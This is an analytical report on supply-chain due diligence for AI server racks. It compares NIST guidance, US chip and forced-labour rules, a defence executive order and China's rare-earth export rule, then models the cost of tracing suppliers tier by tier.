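The sentence about cost comes from the draft, so a buyer that wants to rely on it as NIST's position would first need to check that it appears in the final guide. The draft describes due diligence as a step before entering into an agreement, while the final version covers both new purchases and existing systems, so an operator can also use it on racks that are already running. The final version also replaces "stability" with "resilience" and moves supply chain tiers from the start of the list of categories to the end. NIST does not present the list as a ranking, so the change in order may not be significant.

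NIST's description of the effort became slightly more demanding between the draft and the final version. When announcing the draft, NIST (2024) promised a way to do "the minimum amount of investigative rigor". When announcing the final version, NIST (2026) referred to "the minimum amount of reasonable research and investigative rigor". In both announcements, NIST presents the guide as a quick method for organisations with limited resources and does not promise a complete trace.

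### Which parts the logic-bearing test misses

Buyers following the draft narrow their hardware research by checking whether "logic-bearing components store, send, save, assess, or transmit data". A logic-bearing component, such as a processor, can process signals or follow instructions. The draft does not define the term, so some parts are hard to classify.

Applied to an AI rack, the test gives results like these:

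| Part | Does it pass the test? | Possible problem if the buyer skips it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, CPU and network chips | Yes | Not skipped |
| Management controller | Yes | Not skipped |
| Stacked memory | Yes, because it stores data and contains logic | Not skipped |
| Optical transceiver | Probably, if it contains a signal-processing chip | Hidden dependence on a few laser and wafer makers |
| Voltage regulator | Depends on whether it has a digital controller | Unknown foundry, possible power failure |
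| Copper cable cartridge | No, because it carries data but has no logic | Delay if the main maker's plant closes |
| Capacitor | No | Early failure, untraced tantalum |
| Cold plate and coolant connectors | No | Leaks and overheating |
| Resin film and glass cloth | No | No substrates for new processors |

The test works reasonably well for tampering. Someone who wants to steal data or take control of a server needs a part that can act on data, which a sheet of glass cloth cannot do. The test also spares the operator from investigating hundreds of thousands of capacitors, nearly all of which are harmless.

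But the buyer applies the test to parts as the supplier describes them. If someone hid a chip inside a part labelled as a capacitor, the buyer would not research that part because of its label. Only an inspection could find the chip, and SP 800-161 reserves inspection mainly for critical components.

The logic-bearing test is much less suitable for supply risk. Ajinomoto's resin film and Nittobo's glass cloth both fail it, yet a long stoppage at either company could delay more racks than the loss of many chip suppliers. The draft partly addresses this in its category on supply chain tiers, which covers whether several direct suppliers depend on the same sub-tier supplier. A buyer could find Ajinomoto that way, but only after tracing at least two chains as far as the film. A buyer who used the logic-bearing test to decide where to stop would stop at the chip package.

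The hardware test also misses minerals. The draft lists forced labour and conflict materials among its concerns about a supplier's stability, but a tantalum capacitor contains no logic, so a buyer using the test would have no reason to ask where the tantalum came from.

### One purchase under both guides

An operator buying ten AI racks through an OEM would start by checking the OEM against US government lists of companies that are subject to export restrictions or barred from federal contracts. The draft suggests doing this first because a match may make further research unnecessary.

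If the OEM passes, the operator researches it under the five categories and ranks the rack's components by how critical they are. If the GPUs, network chips and management controllers rank as critical, for example, the operator reviews the OEM's answers about those parts, assesses the risk to its own cluster and negotiates the contract. Boyens and colleagues recommend finishing the risk evaluation before awarding the contract, so the findings can affect which supplier is chosen. After delivery, the operator monitors the OEM for changes, such as a new owner or board supplier.

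A file that follows the guidance would contain:

- a supply-chain risk plan for the cluster, which NIST's *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans* treats as one of three linked plans for a system, alongside security and privacy;
- an inventory entry for the OEM, with its criticality level;
- the results of the checks against government lists;
- a research report on the OEM, with sources;
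- the criticality ranking of the components;
- provenance records for the components the operator chose to cover;
- the supplier review and the risk assessment;
- contract terms on flow-down, inspection and notification of problems.

The operator could leave out a great deal and still follow the guidance:

- the suppliers below its chosen depth;
- the foundry behind each voltage regulator, if it did not rank regulators as critical;
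- the makers of the resin film, glass cloth and capacitors;
- the smelters and mines;
- production records or laboratory tests, if it did not adopt the pedigree enhancement.

Boyens and colleagues provide a scoping questionnaire, which NIST has offered as a fillable form since December 2025. The questionnaire can make files easier to compare, but two operators with identical racks could still have very different provenance records. One might name the foundry and packager of every critical chip, and the other only the OEM and the country of final assembly. An auditor would have to read how each operator filled in the blank in SR-4 before judging either record.

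### Whether buyers should be free to stop at tier one

The second operator shows the main weakness of letting an organisation decide how far to trace. It could write "AI servers" in the blank, record the OEM as their origin, keep its inventory of tier-one suppliers and claim to follow SR-4 and SR-13. KPMG, writing about supplier risk in general, says that watching only the first tier creates an "illusion of safety", because major disruptions often begin in tiers two to four. KPMG has consulting services to sell, but the Chinese involvement deep in the MQ-9 drone's supply chain supports its concern.

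SP 800-161 as a whole is stricter than those two controls. SR-3(1) recommends that buyers attempt to identify single points of failure among lower-tier companies, and SR-3(3) recommends researching suppliers' own dependencies. An operator that never looked past the OEM would ignore both recommendations. It could still make a token attempt, decide that no sub-tier contractor was "relevant", and trace no further.

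A fixed depth would remove that excuse but waste a lot of work. If NIST required buyers to trace every part through four tiers, an operator buying through an OEM would reach the GPU's foundry but stop two tiers short of Nittobo in the earlier example. The operator would also have to trace the rack rails through four tiers of metalworkers and steel suppliers, for almost no benefit. A cloud company buying directly from the ODM would get one tier further than the OEM's customer. Many buyers could not comply, given how hard NIST says provenance is to obtain.

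This is a good argument against tracing everything to the same depth, but the flexible approach also has a problem. Buyers use criticality to decide where to trace, and sometimes they can't tell that a part is critical until they have traced it. Toyota, for example, discovered many of its risks only by mapping its supply chain. Few server buyers would have listed glass cloth as a critical part before the shortage.

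A sensible compromise is to do a quick, shallow search of all the main materials, then choose how far to trace each important part and record the reason for stopping there. The record might trace a GPU package down to its glass cloth, because one company dominates that market, but stop at the OEM for rack rails, because many metalworkers could make a replacement. SR-4 already requires the operator to write down which parts it covers, so the depth and the reason would be two more columns in the same record.

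## Which laws require tracing beyond the first tier

NIST lets buyers decide how far down the supply chain to trace. Four legal measures limit that choice, because what they restrict can enter a product at any tier. Three are American: a ban on certain Chinese chips in federal purchases, an order on the Pentagon's supply chains, and an import ban on goods linked to forced labour in Xinjiang, China. The fourth is a Chinese licensing rule for foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets and electronics. As of early December 2026, only the import ban is fully in force.

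### Section 5949 and chips from three Chinese companies

Section 5949 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2023 forbids federal agencies to buy electronic products or services that include chips designed, made or supplied by the Chinese companies SMIC (a foundry), CXMT (which makes memory chips) and YMTC (which makes flash storage chips), or by their affiliates. The ban starts on December 23, 2027. The government can add companies with ties to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but had added none by February 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington.

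The details come from a proposed rule, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), and could still change. Comments closed on April 20, and as of early December there is no sign of a final rule. Congress set the starting date in the statute, so a late rule would not by itself postpone the ban.

The ban has no tier limit or minimum quantity, so one SMIC voltage regulator is enough to disqualify a rack. The GPU dies and their stacked memory are easy to trace because they come from a few well-known companies outside China. A contractor would have more trouble with the voltage regulators, the flash chips in storage drives and the small memory chips that hold firmware. A chip from a Chinese foundry that the government has not listed remains legal, so the ban is narrower than the Commerce Department's survey question, which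 covered all Chinese-owned foundries.

For "critical systems", mainly those used for intelligence, military command and weapons, the ban also covers products that *use* other products containing banned chips. Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* (2026) points out that this applies even if the agency isn't buying the other product. An intelligence agency's new rack with no banned chips might still fall under the ban because it depends on a separate cooling controller that contains them.

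### What a "reasonable inquiry" would find

Before bidding, a contractor would have to make a reasonable inquiry and certify the result. It would start with its own records and outside sources, such as suppliers' websites, a planned Commerce Department list and supply-chain illumination tools. If these did not settle the question, the contractor would have to require its next-tier suppliers to inquire and certify too, and those suppliers would do the same with theirs.

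To check that a voltage regulator on a server board complies, the OEM asks the ODM, the ODM asks a distributor, and the distributor asks the chip's designer. The designer knows which foundry made the chip and certifies that the chip complies. Each company passes that certification up, but none has to pass up the foundry's name. The OEM would end up with a certificate for the regulator but not know which foundry, or even which country, it came from.

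Crowell & Moring consider the new standard more demanding because the earlier telecommunications ban did not require contractors to pass the inquiry on to their suppliers. The standard of proof is still low, because a contractor acting in good faith can usually rely on a supplier's certificate without an audit.

An OEM's certification of a board becomes less reliable as it depends on more supplier certificates. Suppose a board has 50 different chips and each chip's certificate has a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 60%, so the OEM could certify the board in good faith and be wrong about 40% of the time. In practice, errors would cluster, since one careless distributor might supply many of the chips.

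In 2024 the FAR Council considered requiring bidders to identify the provenance of the chips in each product, according to Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* (2026). It dropped the idea. It also rejected requiring hardware bills of materials, because few electronics companies use them and they would add to the cost, but it left open the possibility of a later rule. Under the proposed rule, a contractor has to report where a chip was designed, fabricated, packaged and tested only if it thinks the chip is banned, and then only as far as it knows.

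### Off-the-shelf servers, old racks and cloud services

Commercial off-the-shelf products are not exempt, so a standard AI rack from an OEM's catalogue would need the same certificate as a custom one. Neither are purchases below $15,000, the threshold under which many federal buying rules do not apply. The proposal does make exceptions for:

- equipment that an agency or contractor acquired before December 23, 2027, including later repairs and spare parts;
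- commercial products with no alternative source, until December 23, 2028;
- chips from a company that the government bans after awarding the contract, unless someone changes the contract to add them;
- most commercial services, but not IT or telecommunications services.

Agency heads could also grant renewable waivers of up to two years if no compliant product was available at a reasonable price and the waiver would not endanger national security. The exception for products without alternatives is harder to plan around because only the government can invoke it, and Inside Government Contracts notes that the proposal doesn't explain who would decide whether an alternative exists.

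An agency that rents AI computing is buying an IT service, so on the proposal's wording the cloud provider would have to certify the servers used to provide it. A rack bought in November 2027 could stay in use with its spare parts, while an identical rack bought in January 2028 would have to comply, which gives providers a reason to buy early. They would still have to disclose any banned chips they knew of in the older racks, because the duty to disclose applies even where an exception does.

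The rule would also require some chip designers that supply federal contractors, directly or through others, to tell their non-federal customers if a product contained banned chips. This duty would cover companies that design chips with American technology and buy from SMIC or a company the government adds later. Wiley Rein notes that buying from CXMT or YMTC would not trigger it. A notice on a website would be enough, so a datacenter operator would have to look for it. A designer that failed to report banned chips to the government would have to pay for any corrective work itself.

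### Executive Order 14415 and the origin of raw materials

President Trump's order of July 20, 2026, on defence supply chains calls for much deeper tracing than Section 5949, because its indentured bill of materials must go back to raw materials and include software. The requirement would apply only to purchases that the Pentagon designates as related to national security.

Sopcisak and colleagues calculate that the regulations will be due by April 16, 2027, if the Pentagon issues its guidance on the January 16 deadline. Contractors would then have to report significant risks within 15 days of vetting their suppliers and submit a corrective plan within 45 days.

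It isn't yet clear whether an AI rack would qualify, because the order leaves the choice to the Pentagon. A cluster for planning military operations seems a likely candidate, but one for processing payroll does not. Steptoe, a law firm, lists other open questions, including whether the mapping rules will make allowances for off-the-shelf products and what counts as the "origin" of a raw material.

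Whether anyone can comply depends largely on what counts as the origin. For a tantalum capacitor, it could be the smelter that refined the metal or the mine that produced the ore. A capacitor maker can find out which smelters its powder came from. If a smelter mixed ore from six mines, the contractor could list all six, but the order does not specify whether that would be a complete answer.

### Protection for small firms and electronic devices

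The White House order tells the Pentagon to seek rules that small businesses, newcomers and non-traditional defence companies can follow "without being unduly burdened". Steptoe stresses that this is not an exemption. The Pentagon could offer simpler forms or longer deadlines, but these would solve only part of the problem, because large contractors would still need data from their small suppliers. If a small company that plates the connectors in a contractor's server were excused, the contractor's parts list would be incomplete.

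The order also directs the Pentagon to review an exemption for electronic devices in 10 U.S.C. 4872, an older law that restricts purchases of certain materials from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law covers two kinds of rare-earth magnet and forms of tungsten, tantalum and molybdenum, and it will add gallium and germanium on December 18, 2027. It has so far applied to material melted or produced in those countries, but from January 1, 2027, it will also cover material mined, refined or separated there. The order also makes waivers harder to get from that date, when a contractor will generally need an approved plan that names the source of the forbidden material and sets a timetable for removing it.

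An AI rack can contain several of these materials, but two exemptions currently cover it, one for electronic devices and one for off-the-shelf products. From January, the off-the-shelf exemption will exclude only products that are at least half restricted material by weight. Tantalum capacitors make up a tiny share of a rack's weight, so a standard rack would still qualify for that exemption.

A rack built to the Pentagon's own design might not count as off-the-shelf, in which case it would depend on the electronics exemption. If the Pentagon narrowed that exemption, the contractor would have to trace the tantalum in the rack's capacitors and, from late 2027, the gallium in any gallium nitride transistors. China produces nearly all of the world's new gallium, so the contractor might trace the gallium and find that it could not use the part. The order sets no deadline for the review.

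### The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act has applied to imports into the United States since June 21, 2022. It presumes that forced labour was involved in any product mined or made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list. Such products may not enter the country unless the importer rebuts the presumption. The law sets no minimum share, so a small amount of Xinjiang aluminium can keep a whole rack out of the country.

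The importer has two ways to get detained goods released. It can show that they have no connection to Xinjiang or a listed company, which means documenting the chain back to the raw materials. Or it can accept the connection and prove that no forced labor went into the goods. The second route requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not." It also requires the importer to have followed the government's guidance and answered all the customs agency's questions.

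For a server, the obvious materials to check are silicon, aluminium and copper. The government named polysilicon, the purified form of silicon used for wafers and solar panels, as an enforcement priority and later added aluminium and copper. A rack contains aluminium in its heat sinks and frames, and copper in its wiring. An importer with good records for the GPUs could still be unable to document where the metal in a bracket came from.

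Moving assembly to another country does not remove the presumption, which applies to the material through every later stage. If customs officers suspected that the GB300 rack's aluminium came from Xinjiang, the rack's Mexican assembly and Taiwanese legal origin would not matter.

Missing records cause companies much more trouble here than under Section 5949. A contractor that doesn't know which foundry made a chip can rely on a supplier's certificate. An importer whose supplier melted together metal from several smelters may be unable to prove where any of it came from, and customs can keep the goods out for that reason alone. However, the law doesn't require importers to routinely report the raw materials in each shipment. Officers choose which goods to stop, so an importer can go years without knowing much about its metals if its racks aren't detained.

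### China's rule on foreign goods

In October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce announced a rule that would have made foreign companies trace the Chinese rare earths in their products. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain foreign-made goods if controlled Chinese rare-earth material made up 0.1% or more of their value. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares the rule to the control the United States has long applied to foreign products made with its chip technology.

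A $20 magnet assembly would reach the threshold with two cents' worth of Chinese material. Global Rift puts China's share of rare-earth refining above 90%, so most makers of such assemblies would probably have needed a licence or proof that they bought the material elsewhere. Exporters also had to notify the next buyer about the controlled material, so some origin information would have travelled with the goods.

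In an AI datacenter, the magnets are mainly in fans, pumps and hard drives. Chipmakers also use rare earths in some materials and equipment. The rule called for case-by-case review of exports meant for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below. Rubin is a 3-nanometre design, so the largest effect on an AI rack might have been a delay at the foundry rather than a licence requirement for the rack itself.

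The part about foreign-made goods was due to start on December 1, 2025, but China suspended it in November after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. On November 9, 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, the ministry extended it to January 10, 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the extension as part of a wider pause in trade measures while the two countries negotiate. Companies have no duty to trace under the rule today, but could have one in five weeks if the suspension is not extended again.

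Two other Chinese export controls are easy to confuse with this one, but neither sets a content threshold that a server maker would have to calculate. The first, in force since April 2025, requires exporters in China to get licences for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets. The second bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony products to the United States, but China has suspended it until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Both affect whether a magnet or transistor maker can get its materials.

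### The four rules compared

| | Section 5949 | Executive Order 14415 | Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | China's foreign-goods rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must act** | Federal contractors and their suppliers of electronics | Contractors at all tiers of designated defence purchases | Importers into the United States | Exporters of listed goods outside China |
| **Depth** | Any tier where a chip enters | Raw materials | Raw materials | Any tier where controlled rare-earth material enters |
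| **Proof** | Reasonable inquiry and certificates | Complete indentured bill of materials, details to come | Records showing no link, or clear and convincing evidence of no forced labour | Content calculation and, at 0.1% of value, a licence |
| **Main relief** | Older equipment, some products without alternatives, waivers | Lighter burden for small firms, form undecided | No minimum share, few practical ways out | Goods below the threshold |
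| **Status in early December 2026** | Rule proposed, ban starts December 23, 2027 | Guidance due January 16, 2027 | In force since June 2022 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| **Parts of an AI rack most affected** | Regulators, flash, memory and other small chips | Potentially everything | Silicon, aluminium and copper | Magnets, and materials used in chipmaking |

A company can comply with one of these rules and learn almost nothing that helps it comply with another. For example, a certificate that a regulator contains no SMIC chip does not identify its silicon supplier, and proof that a heat sink's aluminium came from Canada does not show where a pump's magnets came from. A contractor subject to several of the rules would save effort by asking each supplier once for the maker, the site and the materials, then using that information to comply with all of them.

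### Whether contractors already have the data

The American government assumes that the information exists and that contractors could get it if they had to. In its order, the White House accuses defence contractors of having "historically under-prioritized domestic production and resilience". The proposed chip rule likewise depends on each company being able to answer for what it buys. Some evidence supports this assumption. The Semiconductor Industry Association says chip companies track their suppliers closely, Toyota's suppliers had information that Toyota requested only after an earthquake, and Caldwell argues that industry groups already have usable methods.

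Contractors and their lawyers expect more trouble. The law firm Steptoe warns that a contractor may not have raw-material data for lower-tier commercial components, and might need new certificates, audit rights and contract terms to get it. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, called the chip rule overly broad and asked for a clearer definition of a reasonable inquiry and a more workable reporting deadline (PSC, 2026). It also doubted that American chip production would grow fast enough to replace banned chips in time. In IndustryWeek's *Supply-Chain Restrictions for Defense Contractors Should Be Phased in, Not Rushed* (2026), Christopher Tang of UCLA argues that the executive order will hurt American defence production in the coming years.

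These critics stand to gain from lighter rules, or from clients who worry about heavy ones. But the FAR Council's assumptions look optimistic. Its cost estimate assumes that 45,900 prime contractors will make inquiries and that each has five suppliers, or 229,500 suppliers in all. The council admits that it has no data on the number of suppliers, and a single server board has far more than five. The council also expects only about 2,300 companies, equal to 5% of the prime contractors, to disclose banned chips with their bids in the first year. In the Commerce survey, 38% of companies reported chips from Chinese-owned foundries in some of their products. The survey covered more foundries than the ban does and favoured industries that use many small chips, so the share of companies affected by the ban should be lower than 38%, but it could still be well above 5%.

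The government has the better argument on chips. A chip designer knows which foundry it pays and can answer the question yes or no without naming the foundry. Most of the difficulty is passing the question through distributors and contract manufacturers, which is tedious but possible.

The critics are probably right about raw materials. Requests for origin information have to pass through more companies, each of which can refuse, and some of the records do not exist. A legal duty would get more answers than the Defense Logistics Agency's voluntary survey did, but only from companies that want the business. Nittobo, for example, already has more demand for its glass cloth than it can meet, so it has little reason to accept an American audit clause from a customer several tiers away, especially if the Pentagon's racks are a small part of its sales.

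The threat of penalties could also make the answers worse. Steptoe notes that contractors increase their risk of liability for false statements whenever they give the government information based on third-party data. A cautious contractor will therefore want to write "unknown" wherever it has only a guess from a database. That would be more honest than much of today's supplier data, but the order calls for a complete list. If the Pentagon rejects lists with gaps, it will encourage contractors to fill them with guesses.

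### Commercial datacenters outside the rules

A company in Texas that buys racks from an OEM, trains its own AI models and sells nothing to the federal government has no duty to trace the hardware itself. Section 5949 does not bind it, because it is not a federal contractor or a supplier to one. The executive order does not bind it either. If the OEM imports the racks, the OEM has to deal with any detention under the forced-labour law, though the company may face a delay.

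The forced-labour law would apply to the same company if it imported its own racks, as a large cloud company might. Section 5949 would apply if the company rented computing to a federal agency after the ban began, and the order might apply too if the Pentagon designated that contract. Serving one government customer might therefore oblige the company to investigate servers that also do commercial work, unless it kept separate racks for that customer.

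The three American rules do not apply to a datacenter in Norway or Malaysia if it has no American government customers and its racks are not imported into the United States on their way there. If China revived its rule, the exporter would have to get the licence, although the operator might have to state how it would use the goods. The operator may still benefit from tracing that its OEM does for American customers, but only if the OEM uses the same parts in both markets and shares the results.

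Most tracing by purely commercial operators is therefore voluntary or required by contract. The separate US reporting rule on tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold applies to companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so it does not change this for a privately owned datacenter company. An operator outside all of these rules has no legal deadline for tracing and no minimum number of tiers to trace, even if its racks are identical to those in a federal cluster.

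## What tracing costs and how to choose its depth

An operator with no legal duty to trace its racks has to decide whether the information is worth paying for. That depends largely on how fast the cost grows with each supplier tier. NIST's draft guide says it grows exponentially but gives no figures, so a small model is a useful way to test that claim.

### A four-tier cost model

For illustration, suppose a large server buyer has 200 direct suppliers, and every company in the chain has ten suppliers. Asking one company about its parts and recording the answer costs $500, mostly in staff time. The buyer sends an enquiry to every company in the first four tiers.

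| Tier | Companies, no overlap | Cost | Companies, overlap in tier four | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | $100,000 | 200 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | $1 million | 2,000 | $1 million |
| 3 | 20,000 | $10 million | 20,000 | $10 million |
| 4 | 200,000 | $100 million | 20,000 | $10 million |
| Total | 222,200 | $111 million | 42,200 | $21 million |

Without overlap, tier *k* has 200 × 10^(*k*−1) companies. Each tier costs ten times as much as the one before, so the fourth accounts for 90% of the cost of tracing four tiers. Adding a fifth would raise the total to $1.1 billion.

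In the case with overlap, tier-three companies share many suppliers, so tier four has only 20,000 distinct companies and costs no more to trace than tier three. If tier four narrowed to 50 makers of a specialised material, tracing it would cost $25,000, less than tier one. NIST's claim therefore holds where the supply chain keeps branching, but overstates the cost where it narrows to a few suppliers.

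Even with overlap, the 20,000 companies in tier three name ten suppliers each, so the buyer receives 200,000 names and has to work out which of them refer to the same company. At $5 a name, that adds $1 million.

In March 2011 the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), an industry group, estimated the cost of the planned American rule on conflict minerals, which makes listed companies report on the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products. NAM multiplied 5,994 companies by 2,000 direct suppliers each to get about 12 million suppliers, without allowing for suppliers that serve more than one company. Bayer and de Buhr (2011), in *A Critical Analysis of the SEC and NAM Economic Impact Models*, replied that this was a count of business relationships, and cut it to about 860,000 companies.

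Overlap explains only part of that cut. Bayer and de Buhr assumed that overlap removed 60% of the total, which reduces 12 million to 4.8 million. The rest of the reduction, a further factor of about 5.6, came from leaving out suppliers whose products contain none of the four metals and from giving small companies fewer suppliers. A server buyer can also save money by not asking about tantalum from suppliers whose products contain none of it, such as the company that prints its manuals.

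The 60% was a guess, and there is little data on overlap in computer hardware. *Risk, resilience, and rebalancing in global value chains* (Lund, 2021) counts the publicly known first- and second-tier suppliers of two computer makers. Dell has 7,033, Lenovo has 6,240, and 2,272 of these supply both. If the two companies pooled their enquiries, they would send 17% fewer. The overlap may be greater further down, where a few companies make materials such as resin film, but these figures cover only the first two tiers.

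### Upkeep, checking, refusals and false matches

The model covers a single round of questions and assumes that everyone answers truthfully. Its total of $21 million leaves out several other costs.

Supplier records go out of date as factories substitute parts and companies change hands. If a quarter of the answers needed renewing each year, upkeep would cost about $5 million a year.

Checking the answers costs far more per company than asking for them. Bayer and de Buhr estimate that an independent audit of a company's conflict-minerals reporting costs $25,000 to $100,000. At the lower price, auditing 1% of the 42,200 companies would cost about $10.6 million, half as much as all the enquiries.

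Refusals lower the cost of a trace by leaving suppliers unfound. If half the companies at every tier refuse to name their suppliers, the buyer in the version without overlap would find only 31,200 of the 222,200 companies and spend $15.6 million instead of $111 million. A manager who saw only the bill might think the project had come in under budget, even though it had missed 86% of the companies.

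Software that infers links produces false matches. The Air Force found that three such tools were 60 to 70% accurate. If a tool suggested 20,000 links and 35% were wrong, staff would have to rule out 7,000 false leads. At $200 of staff time each, that would cost $1.4 million. A false match that nobody caught could cost more, because the buyer might drop a good supplier.

### Forecasts and reported spending

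The conflict-minerals rule is a rare case where forecasts can be compared with what companies later said they spent. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2013) records the final forecast from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which wrote the rule. *Cost of Compliance with SEC Conflict Minerals Rule High*, a blog post from The Race to the Bottom, summarises a survey of the companies by Tulane University, where Bayer and de Buhr had made their forecast. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2024) gives a more recent estimate. The table also includes the FAR Council's estimate for the proposed ban on certain Chinese chips.

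| Date | Rule | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | Conflict minerals | $71.2 million | SEC proposal, leaves out suppliers |
| March 2011 | Conflict minerals | $9–16 billion | NAM, 2,000 suppliers for each company |
| October 2011 | Conflict minerals | $7.93 billion | Tulane, reporting companies and their direct suppliers |
| August 2012 | Conflict minerals | $3–4 billion at first, then $207–609 million a year | SEC final rule |
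| June 2014 | Conflict minerals | $709.7 million | Survey of 112 companies, scaled up to all 1,300 that reported |
| 2024 | Conflict minerals | 364,000 staff hours and $72.7 million for outside help, per year | SEC assumptions for 1,009 companies |
| February 2026 | Chip ban | $530 million in the first year, $147 million a year from the fourth | FAR Council, five suppliers per main contractor |

The SEC's forecast of $3–4 billion deserves little weight. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016), a summary of research by Jeff Schwartz and Alexandrea Nelson, the agency adjusted the NAM and Tulane models rather than doing its own research. Some inputs came from an industry survey that 60 of 3,839 companies answered. For one computing cost, the SEC chose $410,000 because it lay between other people's figures of $205,000 and $1 million.

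The Race to the Bottom considers the SEC's first estimate much closer to the reported cost than Tulane's. It was closer in dollars, but the SEC's estimate was too low by a factor of ten and Tulane's was too high by a factor of 11, so neither would have been much use for setting a budget.

Tulane's forecast was more accurate per company than in total. It predicted that reporting companies would spend $2.8 billion, or about $467,000 each, and the survey found an average of $545,962. The total was too high mainly because only 1,300 companies reported instead of the expected 5,994, and because the forecast included suppliers' costs, which the survey did not measure. Small companies, with revenue under $100 million, spent an average of $190,330, according to the law firm Stinson Leonard Street.

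Companies' own staff time made up 59% of the reported total and independent audits less than 0.1%. Posner (2015), a blogger on securities law, reports that about 90% of companies filing full conflict-minerals reports could not determine whether their products were conflict-free. Spending half a million dollars per company therefore usually did not settle that question. Posner assigns the $709.7 million to the second year of reporting, but the survey dates from June 2014, when the first reports were due.

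The old total still affects policy. In June, leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cited $709 million and six million staff hours when they asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the rule. Six million hours is about 4,600 per company, probably mostly to set up new systems. The SEC's 2024 estimate is 481 hours per company, including outside help, though the SEC says this figure does not come from a representative survey. Companies may also be doing less tracing, since SEC staff said in 2017 that they would not recommend enforcing the due-diligence requirement (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 2, 2025*).

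The model's $500 is a reasonable guess for a simple question about chips, since the FAR Council's figures work out at $380 for each supplier's inquiry and $1,118 for each main contractor's. Upkeep also appears expensive, because the council expects inquiries to cost $139 million in the first year and $121 million in every later one. For conflict minerals, by contrast, the SEC expected annual costs to fall to between 5 and 20% of the initial cost. A buyer that needs fresh answers every year should budget closer to the FAR Council's pattern.

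The council expects companies to spend $267 million in the first year on replacement and redesign in response to the answers they get, nearly twice the cost of the inquiries. In each later year, it expects replacement and redesign to cost only about $14 million, far less than the inquiries. The first-year figures are uncertain because the itemised costs for companies add up to $608 million, but the council gives their total as $489 million, so one or more of the items may be too high.

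### A procedure for choosing the depth

These figures make it hard to justify tracing every part to the same tier. A buyer can choose a depth for each part in five steps:

1. Meet the legal minimum, whatever it costs.
2. Rank the remaining parts by the harm their failure, loss or compromise would do.
3. For each of the top parts, identify the tier where that harm could enter, and plan to trace that far.
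4. If there is a choke point on the way, start there and work towards the product.
5. Stop when knowing about a further tier would not change a purchase.

The law may require contractors to trace only a short way up the supply chain, because the proposed chip rule would let them rely on suppliers' certificates (National Law Review, *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*, 2026). The FAR Council also expects most companies to review their whole product range once rather than for every bid, which spreads the cost across bids.

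Starting at a choke point can save a lot of money. Bayer and de Buhr called smelters "obvious choke points" and counted 138 that had enrolled in an industry audit programme by September 2011. At $500 each, contacting them all would have cost $69,000, compared with $430 million for the 860,000 suppliers. But contacting smelters only helps a buyer decide which ones are acceptable. To find out which one supplied the tantalum in a particular capacitor, the buyer still has to ask the capacitor's maker.

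The stopping rule can be written as a comparison. The buyer should trace one more tier if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the answer changes a decision, *L* is the loss the new decision would avoid, and *C* is the cost of getting and checking the answer. If an answer costs $10,000 and has a 2% chance of avoiding a $1 million loss, it is worth $20,000 and the buyer should continue. If the buyer would place the same order whatever the answer, *p* is zero and the trace should stop.

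Purchasing decisions should include when to order, how many spares to keep and what to buy in an emergency. A supplier map that changes nothing today may still save time after an earthquake, as Toyota's did. Bain's *Beyond Cheaper and Faster* (2020) describes technology companies spending months in "war rooms" during the pandemic, tracking shipments by hand and trying to map their second- and third-tier suppliers. Companies that already had these maps could have spent those months finding replacements.

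The rule's weakness is that the buyer has to guess *p* before tracing the part. One way to check these guesses is to trace a random sample of low-ranked parts. If tracing 30 of them revealed nothing that would change a decision, the buyer could be 95% confident that the same was true of more than nine in ten of the rest. But a rack has far more than 30 kinds of part, so a few serious surprises could remain.

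### Three parts of a server

Suppose a commercial operator with no federal customers buys standard Vera Rubin racks through an OEM and applies the procedure to three parts.

**The management controller** ranks near the top because of the danger of tampering. The FAR Council warns that attackers can introduce hidden circuits or malicious firmware while a chip is being made, so the trace has to reach the foundry, the packager and whoever loads the firmware. If NVIDIA buys the controller from its designer, Aspeed, then Aspeed is in the operator's fourth tier and the foundry is in its fifth. Asking the OEM, the ODM, NVIDIA, Aspeed and the three companies below Aspeed would take seven enquiries, or $3,500 at the model's price. The operator stops at the foundry because the next tier makes blank wafers, which have no circuits to alter.

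For the GPU's package substrate, the danger is a shortage, and the operator starts from the bottleneck, the glass cloth that stiffens the substrate. Nittobo makes about 90% of this cloth, which is enough for the operator to assume, for planning, that its racks depend on Nittobo without tracing all six tiers. The operator should ask NVIDIA how much cloth or substrate capacity it has reserved, because the answer could lead the operator to order earlier or keep its old racks longer. If the operator also rents another company's AI processors, it should ask that company too, and the two enquiries would cost $1,000 in total. Identifying the quarries that supply the glassmaker would not affect the order.

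For the **tantalum capacitors**, the concern is that a mine may finance an armed group, and the nearest choke point is the smelter. Many electronics companies publish a list of smelters, so the first step may cost almost nothing. The operator must then decide whether it would reject a server because of a smelter on the list. If not, it should stop there and record that it did not trace the capacitors. If it would, it can ask the OEM which companies make the capacitors, then ask each of them for its smelters. With four makers, the five enquiries would cost $2,500.

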